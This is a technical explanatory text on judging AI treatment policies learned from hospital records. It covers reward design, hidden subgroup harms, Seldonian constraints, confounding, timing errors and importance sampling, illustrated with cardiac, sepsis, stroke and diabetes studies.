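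NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) given encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) given placebo. That is one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs also increased deaths from abnormal rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, puts the risk of such a death at 3.6 times the placebo group's (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9). The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989 and a third, moricizine, in August 1991, each time because of excess deaths.

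A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, had the same pattern, and its measure of heart rhythm could not include patients who had died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients still available for a heart recording, 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo had severe rhythm disturbances. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug, but a drug that killed the patients with the worst rhythms would also look good on this measure.

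Suppose an analyst had rewarded a learning algorithm for every day without extra beats. For patients like those in CAST, it would have recommended encainide or flecainide. The analyst could have had a valid statistical guarantee, with high confidence, that patients would have fewer extra beats, but more than twice as many would have died. A larger set of records would only have increased confidence in the recommendation.

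Survival also needs a definition, such as leaving hospital alive or being alive after 28 or 90 days. In NICE-SUGAR, the harm was clear at 90 days, but at 28 days it could have been due to chance. Counting only deaths before discharge would also favour a policy that sends patients home too early.

### Composite rewards

Patients care about more than survival, so many studies combine several outcomes in one reward. OVISS, a sepsis study discussed later, is one example. The weights on these outcomes determine how much of one harm is worth accepting to avoid another.

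Suppose 80% of patients survive under current practice and 5% leave hospital with permanent kidney failure. Under a candidate policy, 81% survive and 10% have kidney failure. If survival earns 1 and each case of kidney failure costs *w*, the values are

current practice: 0.80 – 0.05*w*  
candidate policy: 0.81 – 0.10*w*

The candidate is better only if *w* is below 0.2, meaning that one death counts as worse than five cases of kidney failure. Doctors and patients may well disagree about that, and more records can't resolve the disagreement. An analyst who sets *w* = 0.1 in a program is making that judgment for them. A reward based on vital signs has another problem, because it may partly reflect how sick patients were to begin with.

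Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, propose using the records to narrow down the weights. They studied when to take intensive-care patients off a mechanical ventilator. Waiting too long increases the risk of infection, while acting too soon can mean having to put the breathing tube back in (reintubation). Their reward combined penalties for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reintubation, and abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator.

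In this method, a set of weights is admissible if it meets two conditions. The policy that an algorithm learns from the weights must have a value within a set tolerance of current practice's value, and the analyst chooses that tolerance. The records must also support a useful lower confidence bound on the policy's value, computed so that the probability of the bound exceeding the true value is no more than a small, chosen level. If the bound is far below the estimate, the policy might be good, but the records cannot show it. When the analyst's first choice of weights is not admissible, the method searches for the nearest weights that are.

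The researchers used records of 6,883 admissions, 3,000 for learning and the rest for testing. They used the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, to measure how well the records could support an evaluation.

| What the starting reward penalised | Effective sample size with the starting weights | Effective sample size with the adjusted weights |
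|---|---|---|
| Only time on the ventilator | 2 | 13 |
| Only reintubation | 25 | 33 |
| Only abnormal vital signs | 113 | 119 |
| All three equally | 80 | 96 |

A reward that penalised only time on the ventilator led to a policy so unlike what doctors did that thousands of admissions provided about as much information as two patients. Adjusting the reward's weights raised that number to only 13. Prasad and colleagues found that the admissible weights mostly put a heavy penalty on abnormal vital signs while a patient is off the ventilator. This favours keeping patients on it for longer, as cautious doctors already do.

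The method is useful for showing that some goals lead to policies that nobody can check from the available records. It is less convincing as a way of choosing the goals, because being easier to evaluate does not make a set of weights ethically right. One adjusted set gave reintubation a weight of –0.06, which, taken literally, rewards it slightly. The study also included only patients who left hospital successfully, so neither the reward nor the evaluation could account for deaths.

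### Harm hidden in an average

Even when everyone agrees on the outcome, a better average can conceal harm to some patients. In the worked example, suppose the candidate raises survival from 80% to 85% in four-fifths of patients and lowers it from 80% to 70% in the rest. The average is

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 70% = 82%.

Among 5,000 patients a year, 200 fewer would die in the larger group and 100 more in the smaller one. The candidate's average of 82% is above the baseline, as the safety criterion requires, and someone who counts every death equally would prefer the candidate to current practice.

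If doctors can recognise the smaller group, they can do better than using either policy for everyone. Using the candidate for the larger group and current practice for the smaller one raises average survival to 84% without making either group worse off. The harder task is identifying the smaller group. The sickest patients are an obvious place to look, because Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients.

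A fifth of the held-out records is only 400 patients. If their records are as informative as the others, the standard error for this group is 0.033 × √5, or about 0.074. A one-sided 5% test for harm would detect the ten-point fall in survival less than 40% of the time. If we again require evidence that the candidate policy is no worse, this group's estimated survival rate under it would have to be at least about 92%. A policy that really raised their survival to 85% would fail that test about five times in six.

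A sensible compromise is to require proof that the policy is no worse than current practice for a few groups chosen in advance for medical reasons, such as severity of illness. Requiring it for every possible subgroup would block almost any policy, while requiring it for none would leave smaller groups unprotected. The policy may still have to exclude a group that has too few records.

### Adding limits on specific harms

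Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), provide a general way to add such requirements. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user still chooses a main reward for the algorithm to maximise but can also name particular harms, each with its own δ. For a treatment policy, each limit has the form

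Pr(average harm under the returned policy > average harm under the current policy) ≤ δ.

The user only needs to recognise the harm when it happens. In the worked example, the harm could be 1 if a patient in the smaller group dies and 0 otherwise. The original safety criterion is the special case in which the only harm is a loss of the main reward. Setting several limits makes the overall test stricter, but their risks of error still add up, as they do when analysts test several policies.

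The researchers tried this on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, in which the body does not make enough insulin. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), describes the experiment in detail. Before a meal, a person with diabetes injects

(blood glucose – target) / CF + grams of carbohydrate / CR

units of insulin. CF and CR are numbers that a doctor adjusts for each patient. With glucose 60 milligrams per decilitre above the target, a 60-gram meal, CF = 12 and CR = 10, the dose is 5 + 6 = 11 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises it to about 12. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, and severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year risk of death.

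The patient was one simulated adult in a program that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. Each day had three meals of random size at random times. The starting policy drew CR at random from 8.5 to 11 and CF from 10 to 15 each day. This range included near-optimal settings and settings that often caused low blood sugar. The algorithm could switch to any of 27 narrower ranges within it.

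The main reward penalised blood glucose for being too high or too low. For a reading of *g* millimoles per litre, it was –(*g* – 6)²/5 below 6 and –(*g* – 6)²/10 above 6, so it penalised a reading three units too low twice as heavily as one three units too high. A separate measure counted only the penalty for low readings. With δ = 0.05, the Seldonian algorithm had to show that a candidate policy would not worsen this penalty. It required the candidate's lower confidence bound to exceed an upper bound on the starting policy's result, and used stricter bounds to account for testing 27 options on the same data.

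For comparison, a standard algorithm chose whichever of the 27 options had the best estimated reward. Over 200 trials, it often chose policies that made low blood sugar worse, even though its reward penalised low readings. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy, and it began to find improvements with one to five months of data. With six months, it almost always returned a new policy.

This protection delayed new policies somewhat. The standard algorithm's choices avoided extra low blood sugar at least 95% of the time once it had about 75 days of data, while the Seldonian algorithm began to return new policies frequently at 100 to 150 days. But a user with real data would not know when the standard algorithm became that reliable. The comparison depended on a second simulator model that reduced the noise in the estimates. Without it, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes made low blood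 sugar worse, though Thomas and colleagues report that this happened well under 5% of the time.

The experiment gives good reason to set a separate limit on a serious harm rather than rely on its weight in a composite reward. It is weak evidence about hospital care, because it used only one simulated patient, the researchers knew exactly how the starting policy chose doses, and each day produced a new result. Hospital analysts have to infer doctors' choices from incomplete charts and may learn only once per patient whether treatment succeeded. Thomas and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle, and Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* reported at the time that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people. The method also cannot limit a harm that nobody specified. If an analyst in the worked example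 set a limit only on deaths among the sickest patients, the candidate policy could still cause more strokes.

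## Checking whether the records allow a fair comparison

The starting policy in the diabetes simulation drew its settings at random, but doctors tend to give stronger treatment to patients who look worse. These patients are more likely to die whichever treatment they receive. A lower confidence bound allows for chance but not for this difference between patients, so analysts have to account for that difference before they can trust any comparison between the candidate policy and current practice.

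### Confounding by indication

Confounding is distortion that arises when a factor influences both the treatment chosen and the outcome. When that factor is the medical reason for the treatment, such as how sick the patient was, epidemiologists call it confounding by indication.

Suppose that 80% of 2,000 patients survive and that doctors give a drug to one patient in four, mostly to severe cases. The drug raises every patient's chance of survival by five percentage points.

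| | Survived with the drug | Survived without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 95 of 100 (95%) | 1,035 of 1,150 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 260 of 400 (65%) | 210 of 350 (60%) |
| All patients | 355 of 500 (71%) | 1,245 of 1,500 (83%) |

In the bottom row, the drug seems to lower survival by 12 points. An algorithm with only those totals would recommend never giving the drug and estimate that 83% of patients would survive. In fact, fewer than 79% would, which is worse than current practice.

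If the records include severity, the remedy is simple. Analysts compare patients within each severity group and then weight the groups by size. Mild cases make up 62.5% of the patients, so the survival rates are

everyone gets the drug: 0.625 × 95% + 0.375 × 65% ≈ 83.8%  
nobody gets the drug: 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 60% ≈ 78.8%

and the difference is the true five points. If the records don't include severity, analysts have only the bottom row, and nothing in it reveals the problem. They would see that doctors gave the drug to 25% of patients, as with the treatments in the worked example, and not that this was 8% of the mild cases and 53% of the severe ones.

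Adjusting for recorded differences between patients does not always make a comparison fair. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) analysed a Korean stroke registry that included patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. Doctors give these patients anticoagulants to prevent another stroke. After statistical adjustment, anticoagulants still appeared to raise the rate of recurrence by one percentage point (p = 0.019). Rhee warns against concluding that the drugs caused this increase. The patients who received them had had more severe strokes, with an average score of 6.8 on the standard severity scale compared with 4.2 for the others, and only 527 patients had gone without the drugs.

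### Causes that nobody recorded

To estimate a candidate policy's value from records, analysts normally assume that the records contain every shared cause of treatment and outcome. At each decision, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to how those patients would have fared under each option. This assumption is called sequential ignorability, and a randomised trial makes it true by design.

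A fair comparison requires the records to include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and hospital records rarely do. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that this requirement almost always fails when nobody knows the rule behind the recorded decisions. Doctors respond to how patients look and what they say, and much of this never reaches the chart in a usable form. Emergency patients may also have no earlier record at the hospital. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and can also make death more likely. The delay would then appear more harmful in the records than it was.

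More records cannot correct this, because every additional record is missing the same information. Suppose that an unrecorded cause inflates a candidate policy's estimated survival by five percentage points, about as much as in the table, so that the estimates centre on 83% when the true rate is 78%. With the worked example's standard error of 0.033, the policy passes the 5% test 23% of the time, compared with 1.2% without confounding. Sixteen times as many records would cut the standard error to about 0.008. The policy would then pass about 98% of the time, so a hospital system with that many records would almost certainly adopt a policy under which more patients die than under current practice.

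The problem gets worse when there are several decisions in a row. Namkoong and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial case in which treatment has no effect. Half of the patients have an unrecorded advantage and always do well, and the other half always do badly. At each decision, doctors are somewhat more likely to treat the patients with the advantage, for example treating 59% of them and 41% of the others. Even with unlimited records, the apparent survival rates at these treatment rates are as follows:

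| Number of decisions | Apparent survival if always treated | Apparent survival if never treated | True survival under either policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 13 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

A patient treated 13 times in a row almost certainly had the advantage. The average sepsis stay that Gottesman and colleagues studied also had 13 steps. The example is extreme because one unrecorded cause influences every decision and completely determines the outcome, but it shows that a mild preference at each step can produce a very large error.

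### How strong would an unrecorded cause have to be?

Nobody can test from the records alone whether they leave out an important cause. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a cause would have to be to overturn the result, and doctors can then judge whether a cause that strong is plausible.

The best-known measure for a single treatment is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It starts from the risk ratio RR, the risk of the outcome in one group divided by the risk in the other, with the larger risk on top:

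E = RR + √(RR × (RR – 1)).

In the observational studies of combined hormone therapy, the relative risk of heart disease was 0.66, or 1.52 when inverted, which gives an E-value of 2.4. An unrecorded characteristic could have accounted for the whole apparent benefit if it was 2.4 times as common among women who did not take hormones and multiplied the risk of heart disease by 2.4. At the upper limit of the studies' confidence interval, 0.84, the E-value is only 1.7.

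If estimated survival is 83% under a candidate policy and 80% under current practice, the ratio of death rates is 20/17. Treating the choice between the two policies as a single treatment decision gives an E-value of about 1.6. Severity of illness could easily have effects that large, so confounding could explain a modest improvement in survival even when chance cannot.

Namkoong and colleagues developed a method for sequences of decisions. They describe the strength of an unrecorded cause with Γ (gamma). Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of receiving one treatment rather than another can differ between two patients who have identical charts but differ in something unrecorded. If Γ is 1, unrecorded causes have no influence on treatment. In the artificial case above, Γ is 2. For any chosen Γ, the method calculates a range for the candidate's value that allows for the worst case.

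The simplest case has a single decision. Suppose that doctors gave the recommended treatment to a quarter of patients and that 83% of them survived. The other three-quarters might have done worse on it, because they may have been sicker. If Γ is 2, their survival rate on the recommended treatment would be at least

0.83 / (0.83 + 2 × 0.17) ≈ 0.71,

and the policy's overall survival rate would be at least 0.25 × 0.83 + 0.75 × 0.71 ≈ 0.74. This lower limit drops below the baseline of 0.80 once Γ exceeds about 1.3. Doctors would only have to give the treatment to 30% of the patients who look robust and 25% of those who look frail, when their charts are the same. This calculation does not even include chance error.

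A cruder bound divides the whole estimate by Γ. It would give 0.42 at Γ = 2 and drop below 0.80 at Γ = 1.04, so it could hardly ever support a policy. The better method uses the known results of the quarter of patients who received the treatment, and the fact that the rest cannot all be the worst possible cases.

When unrecorded causes can influence every decision, the possible error grows so quickly that even a good bound on it is of little use. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that these causes affect only one decision, at a known time. In their example, that decision is whether to give antibiotics when a patient with suspected sepsis arrives. They assume the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results.

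One test of the method used simulated sepsis patients, who received up to five rounds of treatment with antibiotics, vasopressors or mechanical ventilation. Two policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and the one that did was truly better. In the simulation, an unrecorded cause influenced the first antibiotic decision, with Γ = 5. The method could still show that starting antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. With the cruder bound, this could no longer be shown at Γ = 1.75.

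This is encouraging where one early decision carries most of the risk. It is less encouraging for a policy that adjusts fluids and vasopressors every few hours, because doctors may respond to unrecorded signs each time. Namkoong and colleagues also found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps. They knew the true Γ because they had programmed it, but a hospital would have to ask its doctors how much their decisions depend on things they don't write down.

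### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

Even a recorded severity measure can distort the result if the analysis handles it badly, as Rhee's main study describes. Rhee works for JLK, a South Korean medical AI company, and used a registry from 20 large hospitals. It held 129,033 admissions for ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after Korean guidelines changed in 2018.

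The policies covered two decisions, one during the acute phase and one at discharge. Each decision had six options, made up of different combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, or none of them. The main reward depended on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Each extra point lowered the reward by one-sixth of a unit. Death brought a further penalty, and a score of 0 or 1 brought a small bonus.

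Rhee tried five families of learning algorithm and 14 ways of defining the reward. Rhee first compared the five families using a common reward and found no evidence that any of them improved on doctors. Rhee then varied the reward for one algorithm, conservative Q-learning. Rhee estimated the gain with fitted Q-evaluation, which the next section explains.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval | p |
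|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus baseline prognosis | +0.0033 | –0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both minus baseline prognosis | +0.0025 | –0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |

Early deterioration meant a worsening of at least four points on the stroke severity scale within 72 hours. When the reward included a penalty for it, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors' choices (p = 0.0002). That result would remain significant even after a strict correction for testing 14 rewards.

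The gain was small in any case. One point on the disability scale equals about 0.167 in these units, so a gain of 0.0101 is roughly equivalent to one patient in 17 improving by one point.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how sick patients were on arrival. To check, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability at three months from 743 facts known at admission, none about treatment. The model accounted for 70% of the variation in outcomes. Rhee then rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted results. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ended at 3 now received a positive reward, while a patient with a predicted score of 1 who ended at 1 received zero, even though the original reward had rated the second patient much higher. When Rhee made this change for both disability and early deterioration, the gain dropped to +0.0025, which chance could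 easily explain.

In principle, the change should not have affected a comparison between two fixed policies. The prediction depends only on what doctors knew at admission, so removing it from the score shifts the average reward by the same amount under both policies. The gain shrank, which suggests that the evaluation had not properly separated the effects of treatment from those of severity. The gain may also have shrunk because the algorithm learned a new policy for each reward, so the estimates do not all describe the same policy.

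When Rhee removed baseline prognosis from the disability score but not from the deterioration penalty, the estimate fell from +0.0101 to –0.0065, which would make the learned policy worse than the doctors. This drop is more than twice the final one, from +0.0101 to +0.0025. An estimate whose sign depends on how the reward is constructed is not a sound basis for adopting a policy.

### Why the E-value did not catch it

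The estimate of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong unrecorded cause could explain it away. Rhee argues that the E-value could not detect this problem because E-values concern unrecorded causes, and stroke severity was recorded. The distortion came in through the reward, which Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding. An E-value is calculated on the assumption that the analysis has already accounted for everything recorded.

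Rhee's calculation of the E-value is also a problem, because an E-value needs a risk ratio and a difference in average reward is not one. Rhee instead divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential of the result. Rhee acknowledges that this conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high a value. It also makes the E-value depend on both the size of the effect and the precision of the estimate, so a trivial gain can appear robust if the standard error is small enough. The E-value for the same gain was 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 training runs Rhee counted as independent.

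A more common conversion divides the effect by the standard deviation of outcomes. The gain was about 0.06 points on a disability scale where patients' scores had a standard deviation of 1.7. This gives an E-value of about 1.2, so a very weak unrecorded cause could have accounted for the gain. The calculation would have shown that the result was fragile, though not that severity was the source of the error.

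### How far the stroke finding reaches

Other analyses of the registry support the same conclusion. Among 35,744 patients with a disability score after one year, the apparent gain fell from +0.0133 (p = 0.001) to –0.0004 once Rhee removed the effect of baseline prognosis. With a simpler method that estimates outcomes separately for treated and untreated patients, without reinforcement learning, the estimated effect also shrank by 75% after the same correction. Rhee also examined recurrent ischaemic stroke directly, and none of the treatments compared reduced it significantly. This outcome matters because these drugs mainly prevent further strokes, so disability at three months is a weak proxy for their effect.

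Rhee also lists reasons for caution. Only one algorithm went through the full set of reward tests, so the others might have behaved differently. The correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% of it by Rhee's estimate. Allowing for that would raise the +0.0033 in the table to about +0.0045, which is still less than 3% of a point on the disability scale. The study could not reliably detect gains below about 0.006. About 4,900 patients had no recorded outcome at three months, and their strokes had been more severe on average.

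The setting also left little room to improve on current practice, because more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants, as guidelines recommend. The records contained almost no new information between the two decisions, because 98.3% of the recorded features stayed the same and the severity score at 24 hours was missing for about 80% of patients. The study therefore provides little evidence about diseases in which a patient's condition changes from hour to hour.

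The p-values are also doubtful, because they come from 15 training runs on overlapping sets of the same patients and the test treats the runs as independent. The evidence for the original gain was therefore probably weaker than p = 0.0002 suggests. For the same reason, the study shows more convincingly that the estimate was unstable than that the learned policy had no benefit.

The check takes little work. Analysts can apply it to the worked example by predicting each patient's chance of survival from the admission data, subtracting it from the reward and estimating the gain again. If a three-point gain in survival disappears, they should find out why before testing the policy for safety.

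### Errors of timing

A fair comparison also requires the records to show what doctors knew when they made each decision. Many studies, like that of Gottesman and colleagues, divide a hospital stay into four-hour steps and summarise the measurements within each step. But doctors may change a dose several times in a crisis and then leave it alone overnight.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. a doctor starts a vasopressor because the patient's mean blood pressure is 55. The pressure rises to 75 and stays there. If the time step runs from 8 a.m. to noon, the average pressure is 70, so the processed record shows a patient receiving a vasopressor at a pressure of 70. That average includes three hours of the drug's effect. A policy learned from such records depends on information that no doctor could have had at 9 a.m. and that would also be unavailable when the policy is used at the bedside.

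Analysts can avoid this by using only measurements from before each step, but doing so can put events in the wrong order. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) gives an example from simulated diabetes. A patient ate, and the insulin dose then rose sharply to counteract the meal. After the researchers averaged the data in two-hour windows, the insulin appeared to rise before the meal. Averaging also turned short bursts of insulin into gradual changes, so an algorithm would attribute the patient's glucose levels to doses that nobody gave.

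To measure the effect on treatment without risk to patients, Frost and colleagues used an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. The original records came from an expert policy that adjusted insulin at irregular intervals. The researchers made copies that averaged the data over two or four hours, and another that treated every ten minutes as a separate decision. They trained the same algorithms on each version and ran the resulting policies in the simulator.

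The two algorithms designed to improve on past decisions did best when trained on the original records, and substantially outperformed the expert policy. They did less well with ten-minute decisions, worse with two-hour averages, and worst with four-hour averages. The ten-minute version may have done badly partly because its policies were learned as if the dose could always be corrected ten minutes later. When the next correction came much later, the patient could receive too much or too little insulin in the meantime.

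The more serious finding for safety is that evaluation on the averaged records overestimated how well the learned policies would perform. The researchers used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate each policy's performance from the same version of the records it had learned from. With the original records, the estimates were reasonably accurate. With the averaged records, the estimated performance was 1.5 to 3 times as good as that of the policy that generated the records, but in the simulator the learned policies only matched that policy or did worse. The evaluation could not detect the distortion caused by averaging because it used the same averaged records. Testing on held-out patients would not help either if analysts averaged those patients' records in the same way.

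Frost and colleagues note that their simulations used only a few measurements, and that richer hospital data might be less vulnerable to averaging. The policies in the diabetes simulator could also choose any insulin dose, while many hospital studies limit policies to a short list of options. The results don't show how much harm four-hour steps have done in sepsis research, but they are a good reason not to accept that step length by default.

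In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours with otherwise identical methods. Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall, although the pattern varied with the learning setup. Nobody treated patients under these policies, so the ranking depends on estimates from records.

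Shortening the time step from four hours to one would turn the 13 decisions in an average sepsis stay into about 52. Unrecorded causes would then have more chances to distort the estimate, and fewer patients would have received the recommended treatment at every step. Frost and colleagues prefer to keep the irregular times at which doctors made decisions and use methods that account for the length of each interval. This avoids inventing decisions, but analysts still have to identify from the chart when a doctor considered changing the treatment and decided not to.

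### Records from another time

Accurate records of past patients can still be a poor guide to future ones. In Thomas's example, bacteria become resistant after the hospital has collected its data, so the records don't show the change.

Suppose the candidate policy gives the same antibiotic to every patient, while doctors give it to one in four. Before resistance appears, 83% of patients would survive under the candidate and 80% survive under current practice. Resistance then lowers survival by five points among patients who receive the antibiotic. Survival falls to 78% under the candidate but only to about 79% under current practice, because most patients there receive something else. The candidate is now worse, but an analysis of the old records would still favour it by three points. Doctors may also notice that the antibiotic has stopped working and switch to another, whereas a fixed policy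 would keep recommending it until someone updated the software.

Old records can also mislead when treatment and survival both changed over the same years. Suppose a new drug has no effect on survival, but over a decade doctors increased its use from 10% of patients to 40%, while better nursing raised survival from 76% to 84%. Among 1,000 patients from the start of the decade and 1,000 from the end, 82% of those who received the drug survived, compared with 79% of the others. The drug looks beneficial only because patients who received it were more likely to come from the later period. Analysts can correct this by comparing patients within the same year, as long as the records include dates.

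Rhee used only patients admitted after the 2018 guideline change for this kind of reason. This left 44,894 patients out of more than 116,000 with complete treatment records, which made the estimates considerably less precise. To support this choice, Rhee reports that a policy learned from the earlier patients agreed with the treatment of later patients only 65.4% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because much of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the guidelines. When Rhee used records from all years together, the learned policies agreed with doctors 72% or 62% of the time, depending on how the analysis divided the decisions.

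Splitting the records by date can reveal past changes, but not those that come after the last record. If resistance spreads next winter, the hospital will discover it only by monitoring what happens to patients.

### Records from another hospital

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and staff, and some of these differences affect both treatment and survival. If the best-equipped hospitals use a particular drug more often than others do, the pooled records will make the drug look better than it is.

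In the original analysis of the stroke registry, hospitals whose doctors disagreed more often with a learned policy appeared to have more to gain from it. The correlation between agreement and estimated gain was –0.50 across the 20 hospitals (p = 0.027). A hospital manager could have concluded that the hospitals with the most disagreement needed the software most. But when Rhee removed baseline prognosis from the reward, the correlation practically disappeared (–0.03, p = 0.915).

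Differences between hospitals can also help deal with confounding, but only if hospitals that use a treatment more are otherwise no better or worse for their patients. For example, if patients with atrial fibrillation go to the nearest hospital, and some hospitals use anticoagulants more than others, then who receives them is partly a matter of chance. Economists call such a source of variation an instrumental variable. Rhee tried this with 6,458 patients and found that 10 of 28 patient characteristics varied significantly with the hospital's rate of anticoagulant use. The hospitals therefore probably differed in other ways that affected recovery, and Rhee did not rely on the result.

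To test whether a policy works elsewhere, analysts can hold out whole hospitals instead of individual patients. In the worked example, they could learn the candidate policy from some hospitals and estimate its survival rate separately in each of the others. Similar results across different kinds of hospital would make it more plausible that the policy will work in a new one. A hospital that contributed no records should still check the policy against its own patients, if its doctors have treated enough of them the way the policy recommends.

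## Estimating how patients would fare under a policy nobody has followed

In the worked example, doctors treated all 2,000 held-out patients under current practice, but some patients happened to receive the treatments that the candidate policy recommends at both decisions. If the records allow a fair comparison, the survival of these patients shows how others would fare under the candidate policy. Importance sampling estimates a policy's value from such patients, giving each of them extra weight to make up for their rarity.

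### Weighting the patients who match

At each decision, doctors choose the candidate's treatment one time in four, so a patient has a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance of receiving it both times. About 125 of the 2,000 patients should match. Suppose 130 do, and 108 of them survive.

Each matching patient stands in for 16 patients: one whom doctors treated as the candidate recommends and 15 whom they treated differently. In general, if π is the candidate policy and β is current practice, a patient's importance weight is

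w = π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) / β(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) / β(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × …

Each ratio is the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability under current practice. For a patient whose treatments all match the new policy, the weight is (1 ÷ 1/4) × (1 ÷ 1/4) = 16. For everyone else, at least one ratio is zero, so the weight is zero.

The reason this works is that a policy's value is an average over every possible course of illness and treatment, *h*, with total reward R(*h*):

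V(π) = Σ P(*h* under π) × R(*h*)  
= Σ P(*h* under β) × [P(*h* under π) / P(*h* under β)] × R(*h*)

The second line is an average over patients treated under current practice, which a hospital can estimate from its records. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. The probability of a course of illness depends on the treatments chosen, but also on how sick patients are at first and how their bodies respond. Nobody knows the probabilities of these last two exactly, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, as Thomas shows, and only the treatment probabilities remain.

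Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each patient's reward by the weight and divides the total by the number of patients:

(*w*₁R₁ + … + *w*ₙRₙ) / *n* = 108 × 16 / 2,000 = 0.864.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

(*w*₁R₁ + … + *w*ₙRₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) = (108 × 16) / (130 × 16) = 108 / 130 = 0.831.

### Why the two estimates differ

The estimates differ because 130 patients matched instead of the expected 125. With a weight of 16 each, the 130 patients represent 2,080 people, but the ordinary estimate divides by 2,000, which makes it 4% higher. If all 130 had survived, the ordinary estimate would have given a survival rate of 104%. If only 120 patients had matched, with the same proportion surviving, it would have been about 0.80.

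The ordinary estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many sets of 2,000 patients it would average to the candidate's true survival rate. But it varies a lot from one set to the next, because it depends on how many patients happen to match as well as how many of those survive. Its standard error here is about 0.081, compared with 0.033 for the weighted estimate.

The weighted estimate can never go above 100%, but it is usually biased. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this bias changes with the number of records. With a single record, the weight cancels, so the estimate is that patient's result under current practice. As records accumulate, the estimate moves on average from the value of current practice towards that of the candidate. A small set of records can therefore make a harmful policy look closer to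 current practice than it is. The bias is negligible in the worked example because there are many matching patients and they all have the same weight.

Thomas uses 500,000 simulated runs of a grid-crossing task to show how erratic the ordinary estimate can be. The policy he evaluated had a true value of 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average estimate across all the runs matched it to three decimal places. But about 70% of the runs gave estimates close to zero, and one gave 68. With only a few runs, an analyst would usually get an estimate that was far too low, and occasionally one that was far too high.

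Mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, is the variance plus the square of the bias. By that measure, it is reasonable to accept a small bias if doing so greatly reduces the variance, so 0.831 is the better single estimate for the hospital.

### Longer treatment uses up the records

Adding decisions quickly reduces the number of patients who match at every one of them. If doctors still choose the recommended treatment one time in four, the numbers are as follows:

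| Number of decisions | Weight of a matching patient | Matching patients expected among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 500 |
| 2 | 16 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 13 | about 67 million | 0.00003 |

With five decisions, the estimate would depend on about two people. If one lived and one died, the weighted estimate of survival would be 50%, and if both lived it would be 100%.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in their sepsis records. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients received every treatment the learned policy recommended. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the records of only 167 patients.

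The patients who matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because it is easier to match a policy over a short stay. In theory, very large weights on the few long stays that match would correct this imbalance, but a sample this small may contain none. One remedy is to group patients by length of stay, calculate a weighted estimate within each group and average the estimates according to group size. Its weakness is that the policy may change how long patients stay.

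### Support and effective sample size

Importance sampling provides no evidence about treatments that doctors never gave. A candidate policy has *support* if, in every condition, doctors had some chance of giving each treatment that the candidate might choose. In symbols, β(*a* | *s*) must be above zero wherever π(*a* | *s*) is.

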